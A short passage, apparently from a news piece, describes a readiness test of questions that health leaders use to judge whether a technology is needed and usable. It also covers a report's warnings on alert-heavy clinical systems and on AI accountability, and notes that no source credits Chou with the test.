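Health leaders are meant to ask whether a technology meets a real need, what evidence would show its value, and who will act on the information it produces. They are also meant to check that they have the staff, working routines, data and governance to use it. These questions don't produce a score, so two boards could use them and reach different decisions about the same product.

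The accompanying report warns against clinical systems that generate more predictions or alerts without improving decisions. It also treats cybersecurity and accountability for AI as matters of patient safety, and recommends that health systems prepare for quantum computing before it is in routine use.

The warning about predictions resembles Chou's argument about science funding. But no source credits her with any part in the readiness test, which Ilias Zapantis, the director of futures at UCLPartners, explained in the announcement. No source describes what she contributed during her first months as chair.
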